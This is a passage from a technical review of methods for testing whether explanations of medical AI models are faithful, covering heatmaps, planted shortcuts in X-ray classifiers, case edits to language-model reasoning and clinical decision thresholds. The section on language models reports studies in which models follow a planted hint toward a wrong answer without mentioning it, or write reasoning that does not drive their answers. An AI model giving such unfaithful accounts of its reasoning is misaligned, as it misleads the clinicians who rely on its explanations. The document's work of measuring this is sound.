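The share in step 3 is the reliance score. If a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to other age groups and 184 of them become "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, the score is 0.92. Without this check, a heatmap that ignored the tag might be right, because the network might not be using the tag. The thresholds exclude networks that score between 0.10 and 0.85, which use the tag along with the bones. A hospital's model could easily combine a shortcut with medical evidence in the same way.

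Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The planted shortcuts were a tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They tested four heatmap methods, concept activation vectors, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction.

### Images with the tag and images without it

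The result depends on which images the reviewer looks at. A reviewer who suspects the tag can pick an X-ray that has one and request the heatmap for "pre-puberty", but one who doesn't suspect it may look only at X-rays without a tag. The heatmaps for those X-rays can't mark the tag, so this reviewer will notice the fault only if the heatmaps look wrong in some other way.

Adebayo and colleagues measured both situations with structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. For the known shortcut, they compared the faulty network's heatmap of a marked image with an ideal map that shows only the mark. For the unknown shortcut, they compared the faulty and clean networks' heatmaps of an unmarked image. If these look alike, the reviewer has no cause for concern. They also compared the two networks' heatmaps of a marked image, since a close match means that the clean network looks faulty.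 These are the results for hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Mark | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut (higher is better) | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown shortcut (lower is better) | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm (lower is better) | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
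| | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked a known tag, but none showed the blur. Guided backpropagation scored best on the known tag but also raised the most false alarms, which is consistent with its failure in the sanity checks.

The researchers conclude that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag, but the evidence for this is less clear than the researchers suggest. By their own rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so three of the four methods gave noticeably different heatmaps for the faulty and clean networks. The similarity between two clean networks trained from different random starts would be a useful baseline. If that is also about 0.37, the tag doesn't explain the difference. The engineer is in a worse position because she has no clean network to compare with.

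The comparison also changes both what the reviewer knows and which images the reviewer sees. A reviewer who has never thought of a shortcut may still come across images that contain it. For example, *Auditing Sybil* (2026) found that a lung cancer risk model responded to ECG electrodes on patients' skin, while random regions of the lung had almost no effect.

Finding a rare shortcut by inspecting heatmaps takes many images. If 1% of films have a tag, a reviewer who opens 20 random heatmaps has an 18% chance of seeing a tag. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) therefore summarises many heatmaps in a table, organised by the kind of object they mark. The method detected shortcuts present in only a small fraction of images.

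### Concepts, training images and 200 reviewers

Concept activation vectors also required researchers to suspect the shortcut in advance. When Adebayo and colleagues tested a concept for each shortcut, the method detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between the faulty and clean networks.

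Ranking training images by influence revealed the shortcut if the reviewer started from a tagged X-ray, because the top-ranked images tended to have tags too. A common quality score for these rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the correct class. This score was higher for the faulty networks, so it would have made them look more trustworthy.

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. One group was told about possible shortcuts and the other was not. These are the median ratings:

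| Explanation shown | Clean model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Clean model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the shortcuts and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. The researchers conclude that no explanation worked for people who hadn't been told about the shortcuts. This conclusion is slightly harsh, since heatmaps and concept scores lowered that group's median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the clean model's at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a reviewer who is unsure may not stop a faulty model.

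### Why a blur doesn't show up

A heatmap shows where a model's evidence is, so it reveals a tag in one spot more clearly than a blur across the whole background. Suppose a heatmap divides 100 points of importance among 100 regions. If the model relies on a tag in one region, that region gets all 100 points. If it relies on a blur that covers 80 regions, a faithful heatmap gives each of them 1.25 points, and in practice small errors determine which ones look most important. Even a reader who noticed that the background mattered couldn't tell from the heatmap whether the model was using its blur, its brightness or an object in it.

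A blur is also partly a missing feature, since it removes sharp edges. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that heatmaps can't highlight a missing feature and can miss a model's reliance on colour profile or object size.

Comparing heatmaps across several models can reveal a diffuse shortcut, but only if the tester already suspects it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, planted the patient's sex as a shortcut without altering any image. They selected 10,000 chest X-rays so that 4,975 of the 5,000 with a pleural effusion came from women and 4,975 of the 5,000 without one came from men. They trained one network on this set, one on a balanced set and one to predict the patient's sex. For each network, they ranked the regions of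 the X-ray by their typical importance in that network's heatmaps.

The biased network's ranking closely resembled the sex network's, even after the researchers removed the part that the balanced network's ranking could explain. The remaining correlation was 0.91 for one network design and 0.79 for another, and it fell towards zero as they balanced the training films. To use this method, researchers need a specific shortcut to test for, such as sex, and enough data to train a balanced network.

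As a simpler test, Achara and colleagues also predicted the patient's sex from the effusion network's internal activity. This worked about as well for the balanced network (AUC 0.909) as for the biased one (0.924), so the test couldn't show which network relied on sex.

### A classifier in place of the reviewer

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain information about a shortcut that people can't see. They also objected to using structural similarity as a measure. In their tests, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996 on both the unknown-shortcut and the false-alarm comparisons. Adebayo and colleagues had measured a structural similarity below 0.00023 between two images of random noise, so the values evidently depend on the images and settings.

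Their alternative replaces the human reviewer with a classifier:

1. Train 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without it, each from a different random start.
2. Compute explanations from 70 networks of each kind, using images that the networks weren't trained on.
3. Train a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network it came from.
4. Test the classifier on new images and the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

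The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5. The shortcuts were a small square, a stripe, and random noise added to every pixel. On flat shapes such as hearts and ovals, heatmaps from Integrated Gradients scored 0.80 for the square, 0.83 for the stripe and 0.72 for the noise. On pictures of three-dimensional objects, they scored at least 0.98 for all three. On these pictures, the classifier was almost always right even for unmarked images from classes never linked to the shortcut, where a person would see nothing odd. On the flat shapes, its accuracy for such images was only 0.59 to 0.69.

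These results support the idea that a shortcut leaves traces in heatmaps, even when the shortcut is diffuse or the image doesn't contain it. But they don't solve the problem for an engineer who doesn't know what the shortcut is, because she couldn't build the networks needed to train the classifier. It learned from 140 networks, half of which had the same shortcut it was later tested on. Training the classifier on squares and testing it on stripes would be closer to her situation. The classifier also doesn't identify what the shortcut is, and the shapes are far simpler than X-rays.

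### Tags, lines and dark corners on chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted shortcuts in a chest X-ray classifier for an enlarged heart. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area to between 0% and 100% of the positive training films, and used the same mark at the same rate in the test films. As the mark became more common, the AUC rose to almost 1, so the most faulty classifiers would have looked best on an ordinary test.

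The test used only films on which adding the mark changed the diagnosis, and measured how much of the mark fell within the top tenth of the heatmap. Of five methods applied to an ordinary network, SHAP did best. It was very good at finding tags, which fit inside one of the patches it scores, but worse at finding the lines. Attri-Net, a network that computes its diagnosis from its own heatmaps, gave the most consistent results across the three marks.

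Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking finished networks. This is consistent with the discouraging results from 2022, because Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP, and every film in this test could be shown with its mark. The test supports using SHAP to confirm a suspected local shortcut, but not to rule out an unknown one.

### Tests from 2026

Newer work has tried to find shortcuts without researchers having to suspect them first. *S²COPE* (2026) generates its own names for concepts in images. In a collection of skin photographs where coloured patches accompany benign lesions, it produced names such as "orange circular marker" without any information about the patches. A separate test confirmed that the classifier relied on the patches. Inserting one made the classifier wrong on 74.9% of the malignant images that it had previously classified correctly. After the researchers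 filtered out images with patches and retrained the classifier, the figure was still 59.9%. This approach can find a visible shortcut, but a blur or a patient's sex may be much harder to name.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested concept methods by adding a microscope-lens artefact to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in a training set. Their method divides the variation in a layer's activity among a list of concepts and the diagnosis. Where two concepts overlap, the stronger one gets the shared part. At the network's output, the artefact's share of the total for all listed concepts and diagnoses rose from about 0% to 43% as the artefact became more common in training.

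They then examined a network that had never seen the lens during training, using test images in which the lens increasingly coincided with melanoma. ICON gave the lens less than 1%. A standard method, which measures how easily a concept can be read from the network's activity, gave it up to 12%, and the scores from concept activation vectors stayed high. The scores from these older methods reflected a correlation in the test images rather than a fault in the network.

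ICON's rule for shared variation could cause the opposite error. If a shortcut almost always accompanies the disease in the test images, ICON may attribute the shortcut's effect to the diagnosis. ICON also can't identify a concept missing from its list, although it reports how much variation the list leaves unexplained. For example, in a network that estimates age from brain scans, about 22% of the output's variation was unexplained.

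A network can still rely on a shortcut after training has changed its heatmap. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted a coloured patch, a matching background or a colour cast over the whole image. They measured reliance by testing each network on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone. Training that rewarded networks for keeping their heatmaps on the clothing raised the share of importance that fell there by up to 14 percentage points on average. But it improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut stopped predicting the answer. Training on images of the clothing alone improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but helped less with the colour cast, which remains on the clothing after the background is removed.

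### When a sound model looks faulty

A highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a heatmap can also mark a tag that the model doesn't use. Adebayo and colleagues took heatmaps of tagged hand X-rays from networks that hadn't learned to use the tag and compared them with the ideal map for a network that had. The similarity was 0.46 to 0.61.

Such false alarms matter because faulty models may be a minority. Suppose 10 of 100 models rely on a tag, and a heatmap marks the tag for 9 of those 10 and for 45 of the 90 sound models. The reviewer gets 54 alarms, of which only 9 are correct.

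Clark and colleagues measured how large this effect can be by training networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of images. A watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one set, on half of each in another, and on none in the third. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance heatmaps gave to that area, depending on the method, but whether the watermark had predicted the animal during training explained only 2% to 3%. They found a similar problem with lightness, a diffuse cue, whose importance followed the brightness of the test image in four of the five methods, however the network had been trained.

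Some apparent false alarms may be correct, though. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on ordinary images but 0.85 on images where the watermark mostly accompanied dogs, so the unfamiliar mark did affect them. The networks trained with watermarks on half the images of each animal provide a better example of false alarms, because their AUC stayed at about 0.89 on every test set.

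Sun and colleagues' test has a related flaw. They expect heatmaps from a network trained without the mark not to highlight the mark, but they include only films on which adding it changes the network's diagnosis. Even this network responds to the mark on those films, so a faithful heatmap should highlight it.

A reviewer can check an alarm by pasting the tag onto untagged films and recording how often the diagnosis changes. This gives the reliance score without retraining the model. The reviewer should also record the change in the model's score, because a tag that rarely changes the diagnosis may still move many patients' scores closer to the decision threshold.

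## Testing the written reasoning of medical language models

When a language model gives a diagnosis with written reasons, a tester can edit the case or the reasons and run the model again, much like pasting a tag onto an X-ray and rerunning an image model. Written reasons are in one way easier to test than a heatmap or a vision-language model's attention map, because they name the findings that supposedly mattered.

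### Three edits to one case

Suppose a model receives this case: "A 58-year-old woman became short of breath this morning. Breathing in hurts, her left calf is swollen, and she took a long flight two days ago." The model answers "pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lungs) and cites the pain, the calf and the flight. The tester can then make three kinds of edit:

1. Delete a symptom. Remove the words about the calf and ask again.
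2. Reverse a finding. Write "neither calf is swollen". After a deletion, the model may assume that nobody examined the calf, but a reversal gives it evidence against a clot.
3. Alter the reasoning. Leave the case alone, rewrite the model's reasoning so that it argues for pneumonia, cut off the answer, and let the model continue from there.

Editing the case tests whether the answer depended on the calf finding, while editing the reasoning tests whether it depended on the text the model wrote. The two tests can give different results. A model might reach a diagnosis of embolism while processing the case and then correctly list the findings that led to it. Changing the list wouldn't change the answer, even though the original list was accurate.

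### Deleting what the model cited

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (September 2026), Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi tested six models on 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five. The researchers then deleted the mention of one concept at a time, asked the question again, and counted the concept as causal if the answer changed. On average, 23.3% of the cited concepts met this test. The rate was lowest for symptoms, at 19.2%.

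Bolla and colleagues point out that this test measures behaviour and can't rule out that a model used a concept. Other clues in the case may lead to the same answer, or the model may fill the gap from what it learned in training. Removing a phrase can also make the question less coherent, which could change the answer for an unrelated reason. The score may therefore be too low or too high.

A model's answer may also change without any deletion. The researchers measured this for other purposes, by asking each question ten times and by having GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times while keeping the clinical details. Their figures can serve as a rough negative control:

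| Model | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording | Runs that differed from the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% | 27% |

For the last three models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as deleting a cited concept. Their deletion scores are therefore weak evidence that any cited concept mattered. The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, because deletion changed their answers more than twice as often as rewording did. The comparison is approximate, since rewording alters the whole question and may make a clinical detail less clear.

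This instability may also explain why deleting a cited concept changed 21% of correct answers but 40% of incorrect ones. The researchers call this a paradox and suggest that models reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that answers given with low confidence are more often wrong and also more likely to change after any edit.

One of the researchers' examples shows why a changed answer needs checking. In a case about a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate, deleting three of the five concepts that GPT-4o-mini cited changed its answer. Two of the three, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, were the model's conclusions and don't appear in the case as printed. It's unclear what the researchers deleted, so the answer may have changed by chance. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026),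 a review, also warns that a changed answer doesn't by itself show that the explanation was faithful.

The figure was lower still for more capable models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. For each reasoning step, the models had to quote the words in the question that supported it. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "redacted", and only about 10% of these replacements changed the answer. The researchers consider this figure a lower bound, because removing one step at a time misses steps that work together. They also acknowledge that the word "redacted" may itself affect the answer.

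Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT-5 started with only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, and its accuracy fell slightly overall.

Both studies counted only changed answers, which is a coarse measure. If deleting the swollen calf from the case description lowered the model's probability of embolism from 95% to 60%, the answer would stay the same and the calf would count as unused.

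### The chain-decoupling rate

In a larger audit, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (August 2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues tested the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They used 14 models and 200 questions from each of four medical collections. Eleven were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers made 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the reasoning and 13 to the question. The question edits included changing the patient's age or sex, negating a symptom, swapping "acute" and "chronic", and adding an irrelevant sentence.

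An answer flip is a poor measure for these edits because the right answer often stays the same. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still chose acetazolamide. The unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model took the edit into account or missed it.

Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions. Both said the correct answer was clearly unchanged for 60.4% of them, and for 98.5% neither said it had clearly shifted. Xu and colleagues describe the second figure as the share of clinically meaningful edits that left the original answer defensible. That overstates it a little, because the figure includes ambiguous cases and about a quarter of the sample had only an irrelevant sentence added. Even so, a good model should usually keep its answer after these edits, so a low flip rate doesn't show whether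 a model took the edits into account or ignored them.

The researchers therefore also checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the new detail. These are the results for 10,615 changes of age, sex, negation or severity in the 11 open models:

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

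The chain-decoupling rate, the share of edits that appear in neither the reasoning nor the answer, was 72.9% overall and ranged from 25.6% to 95.9% across models. This check looked for particular words in the reasoning. When a language model judged the reasoning by its meaning instead, the overall rate was nearly the same, at 74.3%. The researchers couldn't calculate the rate for the three commercial models because they had not saved those models' reasoning.

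The 72.9% rate is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it appears. If a new detail has no effect on the answer, a faithful explanation doesn't need to mention it. The edits weren't limited to findings the model had cited, so many of the 72.9% may be harmless omissions. The rate counts harmless omissions the same way as worse errors, such as the mountain sickness example, in which Llama's reasoning still described the condition as acute after the edit changed it to chronic.

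The 16.6% is more worrying, because in those cases the answer changed and the reasoning didn't mention the edit. Some of these changes probably reflect general instability, because in all nine open models without special reasoning training, adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the patient's coffee drinking, changed more answers than reversing the severity did. But someone reading the reasoning wouldn't learn about that instability either.

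Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct, to see whether the models' written reasoning would mention this hint. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasons, while Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases. Leaving out the hint is stronger evidence of unfaithful reasoning than an unchanged answer after a deletion, because the researchers know what influenced the answer. As with a planted hospital tag, though, the method tests only the influence the researchers planted.

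### Changing the reasoning itself

Xu and colleagues also cut the reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, or changed a number, and had the model continue to an answer. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models. They conclude that the written reasoning is "decorative", meaning it doesn't drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did drive the answer.

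Stable accuracy only partly supports this conclusion, because accuracy can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Cutting the reasoning short changed 30% of Mistral-7B's answers, and inserting an irrelevant note changed 15%, yet its accuracy rose slightly when averaged over the edits. For Qwen2.5-14B, the shares were 17% and 1%. Both models' answers therefore depended on the text to some extent.

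The edits were also fairly mild. The models still had the question and could solve it again, and none of the edits changed the reasoning to support another diagnosis, as in the pneumonia example. Leaving the reasoning out gives better evidence that these models don't need it. Among the nine open models without special reasoning training, the median difference in accuracy was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly.

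### Weighting changed answers by harm

Some changed answers are more dangerous than others, so Xu and colleagues also calculated a harm-weighted score. They called an answer urgent if it contained any of 18 terms, such as "sepsis", "stroke" or "cancer". A change from an urgent answer to a non-urgent one counts 1.0, because it could mean a missed emergency. The reverse change counts 0.3, and a change between two non-urgent answers counts 0.5. The weighting follows the same idea as setting a decision threshold by the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms.

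Suppose two of ten edits change the model's answer, one from "sepsis" to "viral infection" (scored 1.0) and one from "gastritis" to "acid reflux" (scored 0.5). If unchanged answers count as zero, the overall score is (1.0 + 0.5)/10 = 0.15. The published scores for the open models, 0.06 to 0.20, imply that the researchers counted unchanged answers this way.

The score doesn't account for whether the new answer is right. If an edit removes the patient's fever, moving away from sepsis may be correct. The list of terms also misses most of the harm. The two clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers and agreed that 10 were harmful, but the terms flagged only 2 of the 75. A change of treatment can be dangerous even when neither option mentions an urgent disease. The ranking of models stayed the same when the researchers varied the weights, but this doesn't make the score a reliable measure of harm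 if the terms fail to detect it.

### Removing the reason for a rejection

Clinical trials have written entry criteria, which makes a stated reason for admitting or excluding a patient easier to test. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, from September 2026, introduces VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient may join a trial. A language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's chart into logical formulas. A solver, a program that checks whether the formulas can all be true together, then makes the decision. It also finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse that decision.

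*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) compares VERDICT with systems in which a language model makes the decision itself. Suppose the woman with the embolism applies for a trial and a system rejects her because her kidney function is too low. The test has five steps:

1. Extract the stated reasons for the rejection.
2. Have a language model edit the chart just enough to remove them, here by raising the kidney result above the trial's limit.
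3. Have another model check that the edit removed the reasons, created no new ground for rejection and left a believable chart. Discard the edit if it fails.
4. Rerun the same system on the edited chart.
5. Count the share of rejections that become acceptances.

If the system still rejects her, low kidney function wasn't the whole reason. It may still have been a real one, because she might also take a drug that the trial forbids. The test therefore measures whether the listed reasons fully account for the rejection. These are the main results with the strongest editor and checker:

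| System | Edits that passed the check | Rejections reversed | Reversed, adjusted for a clinician's audit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 67% | 84.3% | 80.9% (56–95) |
| Step-by-step prompt, GPT-4.1 | 84% | 65.0% | 72.7% (65–82) |
| TrialGPT | 62% | 61.1% | 55.3% (41–61) |
| Single prompt, asked what would have to change | 88% | 57.7% | 55.8% (44–67) |
| Single prompt | 95% | 48.9% | 51.4% (40–68) |
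| ZSPM | 84% | 26.6% | 24.1% (17–30) |

Asking the single-prompt system to list the changes that would make the patient eligible raised its rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%. Language models therefore often fail to identify what would reverse their own decisions. Another possible cause of ZSPM's very low rate is that the researchers removed only the reasons it had tied to explicit evidence in the chart, so a rejection that also depended on missing information would stand.

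VERDICT's solver guarantees that changing the listed facts in its formulas reverses the decision. The guarantee doesn't cover the language model that reads the edited chart, which helps explain why the rate is below 100%. VERDICT's lead is also uncertain. A clinician judged only 7 of VERDICT's 15 sampled edits valid, compared with 86 of 103 for the other systems, and VERDICT's adjusted interval overlaps that of the step-by-step prompt. The patients were synthetic, and because the researchers tested only rejections, the results don't show whether the stated reasons for accepting a patient are equally reliable.

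### When symptoms can replace each other

*Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (Ahmed, October 2026) applies a leave-one-symptom-out test to a model that chooses among 24 diseases. The test removes one clause at a time from the patient's description and records how much the probability of the disease falls, which is the comprehensiveness measure applied to a single clause.

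The model doesn't write out its reasoning, so the test produces an explanation instead of checking one. In a description of psoriasis, removing "dry silvery scales peeling off" lowered the probability of psoriasis from over 99.99% to 0.12%, and the model switched to impetigo, a bacterial skin infection. Removing any other clause had almost no effect. In descriptions of asthma and malaria, no single clause changed the probability by more than 0.02 percentage points, because the remaining symptoms still indicated the disease. Ahmed wrote all four descriptions used in the test, so they illustrate the method but don't show how often either pattern occurs.

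Probabilities close to 100% can also make an effect hard to see. Removing "severe shaking chills" roughly halved the odds of malaria, from about 5,000 to 1 to about 2,500 to 1, but lowered the probability only from 99.98% to 99.96%. Log-odds would show this change more clearly.

As with the hospital's token and lettering, redundancy can make an accurate explanation fail a deletion test. Suppose the model in the embolism case gives that diagnosis whenever at least two of the pain, the calf and the flight are present. Deleting any one leaves the answer unchanged, so the test counts none of the three cited findings as causal, even though the answer depends only on them. The answer changes if a tester deletes any two. With five cited findings, a tester can try all 31 possible combinations, but trying every combination of regions in an image is rarely possible. The studies of MedQA questions deleted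 only one finding or quotation at a time, so their low scores partly reflect redundancy.

### Edits made by another model

Xu and colleagues edited the cases with fixed rules, which are easy to repeat but crude. One rule changes a middle-aged patient's age to 5, 12, 75 or 85, regardless of the other details in the case. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of the edits, and one judged 5.6% invalid while the other judged 26.9% invalid. A language model used in place of fixed rules can adjust the rest of the case to fit the edit, but it may also change details the tester wanted to keep.

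Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six language models a harder editing task. Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a MedQA case that would turn a specified wrong option into the correct one, then answer the edited question. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. In one success, MedGemma doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which correctly doubled the heparin dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, GPT-4o-mini changed a man with inflamed bowels into a woman, which was irrelevant to the answer.

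Deleting a symptom is much easier than making a specified option correct, so the 25.3% doesn't measure how well models can do it. Some of the specified options may have been impossible to make correct with a small change. GPT-4o-mini, one of the six tested models, judged the plausibility of 837 of the 900 edits, including at least 87 of its own, and no clinician reviewed them. Purkayastha and colleagues counted an attempt as valid only if the model's answer changed to the specified option. That rule suits their question but would ruin a test of faithfulness, because a tester who keeps only the edits that changed the answer will conclude that every edited finding mattered.

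The procedure used for VERDICT avoids this problem by checking each edited chart before rerunning the system. But like many tests with edited images, it has no neutral control. Here, that would be a chart that the same editor has reworded without changing its medical content.

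## From a change in score to a change in clinical decision

Editing a case either changes a language model's answer or doesn't. Most other diagnostic models return a score, which changes a little when almost any evidence is removed. Whether that change matters to the patient depends on the decision threshold. A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 may leave the treatment unchanged, while a fall from 0.14 to 0.08 may lead a surgeon to cancel an operation.

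### Where a threshold comes from

In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease has to be before a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their reasoning, which compares the expected value of treating with that of not treating. Let $p$ be the probability of disease, $B$ the benefit of treating someone who has it, and $H$ the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile on average when $pB \ge (1-p)H$, which rearranges to

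$$p \ge \frac{H}{H+B}.$$

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend advanced surgery when that probability is 10% or higher. Surgeons who follow this advice accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a woman with cancer. The formula assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of patients with a score of 0.10 have the disease.

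People set different thresholds because they disagree about benefits and harms. When clinicians from several countries discussed ADNEX, their thresholds ranged from 5% (accepting 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer) to 40% (accepting three for every two cancers). *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* adds that withholding treatment does more harm to a severely ill patient, which lowers the threshold, and that researchers have no agreed method for measuring the threshold.

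Developers often avoid the question by choosing the cut-off that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine, and that it implies a threshold equal to the prevalence of the disease. In their ADNEX data, 49% of the tumours were malignant, so the threshold would be 49%. That would mean accepting only about one unnecessary operation for each cancer, whereas the usual recommendation is to accept nine.

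Doctors can also order another test before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), therefore replaced the single threshold with two. Below the testing threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor treats without waiting for a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives both from the accuracy of the test. If the test itself is harmless, the odds of disease at the two thresholds are

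$$\frac{H}{B}\cdot\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{\text{sensitivity}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{H}{B}\cdot\frac{\text{specificity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}}.$$

If the ratio of benefit to harm is 9:1 and the test has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, testing is worthwhile when the probability of disease is between 2.4% and 47%. That range would be narrower if the test itself carried risk.

### Margin and flips

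A patient's margin is the distance between the model's score and the threshold, measured in log-odds:

$$m = \operatorname{logit}(p) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A positive margin means that the hospital acts. In an invented example with a threshold of 10%, a tester removes the region that a heatmap highlights from the scans of two patients:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
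|---|---|---|
| Score before and after | 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.14 → 0.08 |
| Fall in score | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Margin before and after | 4.39 → 2.60 | 0.38 → −0.25 |
| Decision before and after | Treat → treat | Treat → don't treat |

A's score fell more than B's, but only B's decision changed. A's drop was also larger in log-odds, at 1.79 compared with 0.63. A's decision stayed the same because A started much further above the threshold, with odds of disease 81 times the threshold odds, compared with only 1.5 times for B.

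The result also depends on which actions are available. If the doctor can order the test described above, they will still treat A and send B for the test after the removal, so neither decision changes.

Over $n$ patients, the flip rate at threshold $t$ is the share whose decision changes:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d_t(x_i)\neq d_t(x_{i\setminus R})\big],$$

where $d_t$ is 1 if the score is at or above $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $x_{i\setminus R}$ is patient $i$'s scan without the highlighted region.

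A decision flips when the threshold lies between the scores before and after removal. Patient A's decision flips at thresholds above 60% and no higher than 90%, and patient B's at thresholds above 8% and no higher than 14%. For a threshold chosen uniformly at random between 0% and 100%, the probability of a flip is 30% for A and 6% for B, which equals the fall in each patient's score in percentage points. So if removal only lowers scores, the average fall equals the flip rate averaged over all possible thresholds. An ordinary deletion test therefore gives equal weight to thresholds of 75% and 10%, even if no clinician would use 75%.

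Counting flips, or changes in a model's prediction, is an established way to test explanations. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanations for language models, defines two versions. One is the share of predictions that change when the tester removes the most important word. The other is the average share of words the tester has to remove, in order of importance, before the prediction changes.

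*WeNLEX* (2026) introduces a system that writes explanations for a classifier's chest X-ray diagnoses. To test a sentence, the researchers had another model, CheXagent, draw boxes around whatever the sentence described. They masked the boxes, ran the classifier again, and recorded how often the diagnosis flipped and how much the classifier's output changed on average. Two versions of the system explained the same classifier. One had a higher flip rate (94.72% against 91.95%) but a smaller average change (0.267 against 0.319). Both flip rates are hard to interpret because the main comparison doesn't include a test that masks random boxes of the same size.

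In these tests, a flip is a change in the model's predicted label. One can combine the tests with clinical decision theory by measuring flips at a threshold derived from harms and benefits and reporting the margin in log-odds, but this combination isn't an established test of explanations.

### Important to the score but not to the decision

An importance score can describe a model's output correctly and still mislead someone who wants to know the reason for a decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show this with a system that acts when its score reaches 1. It has three features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the score is

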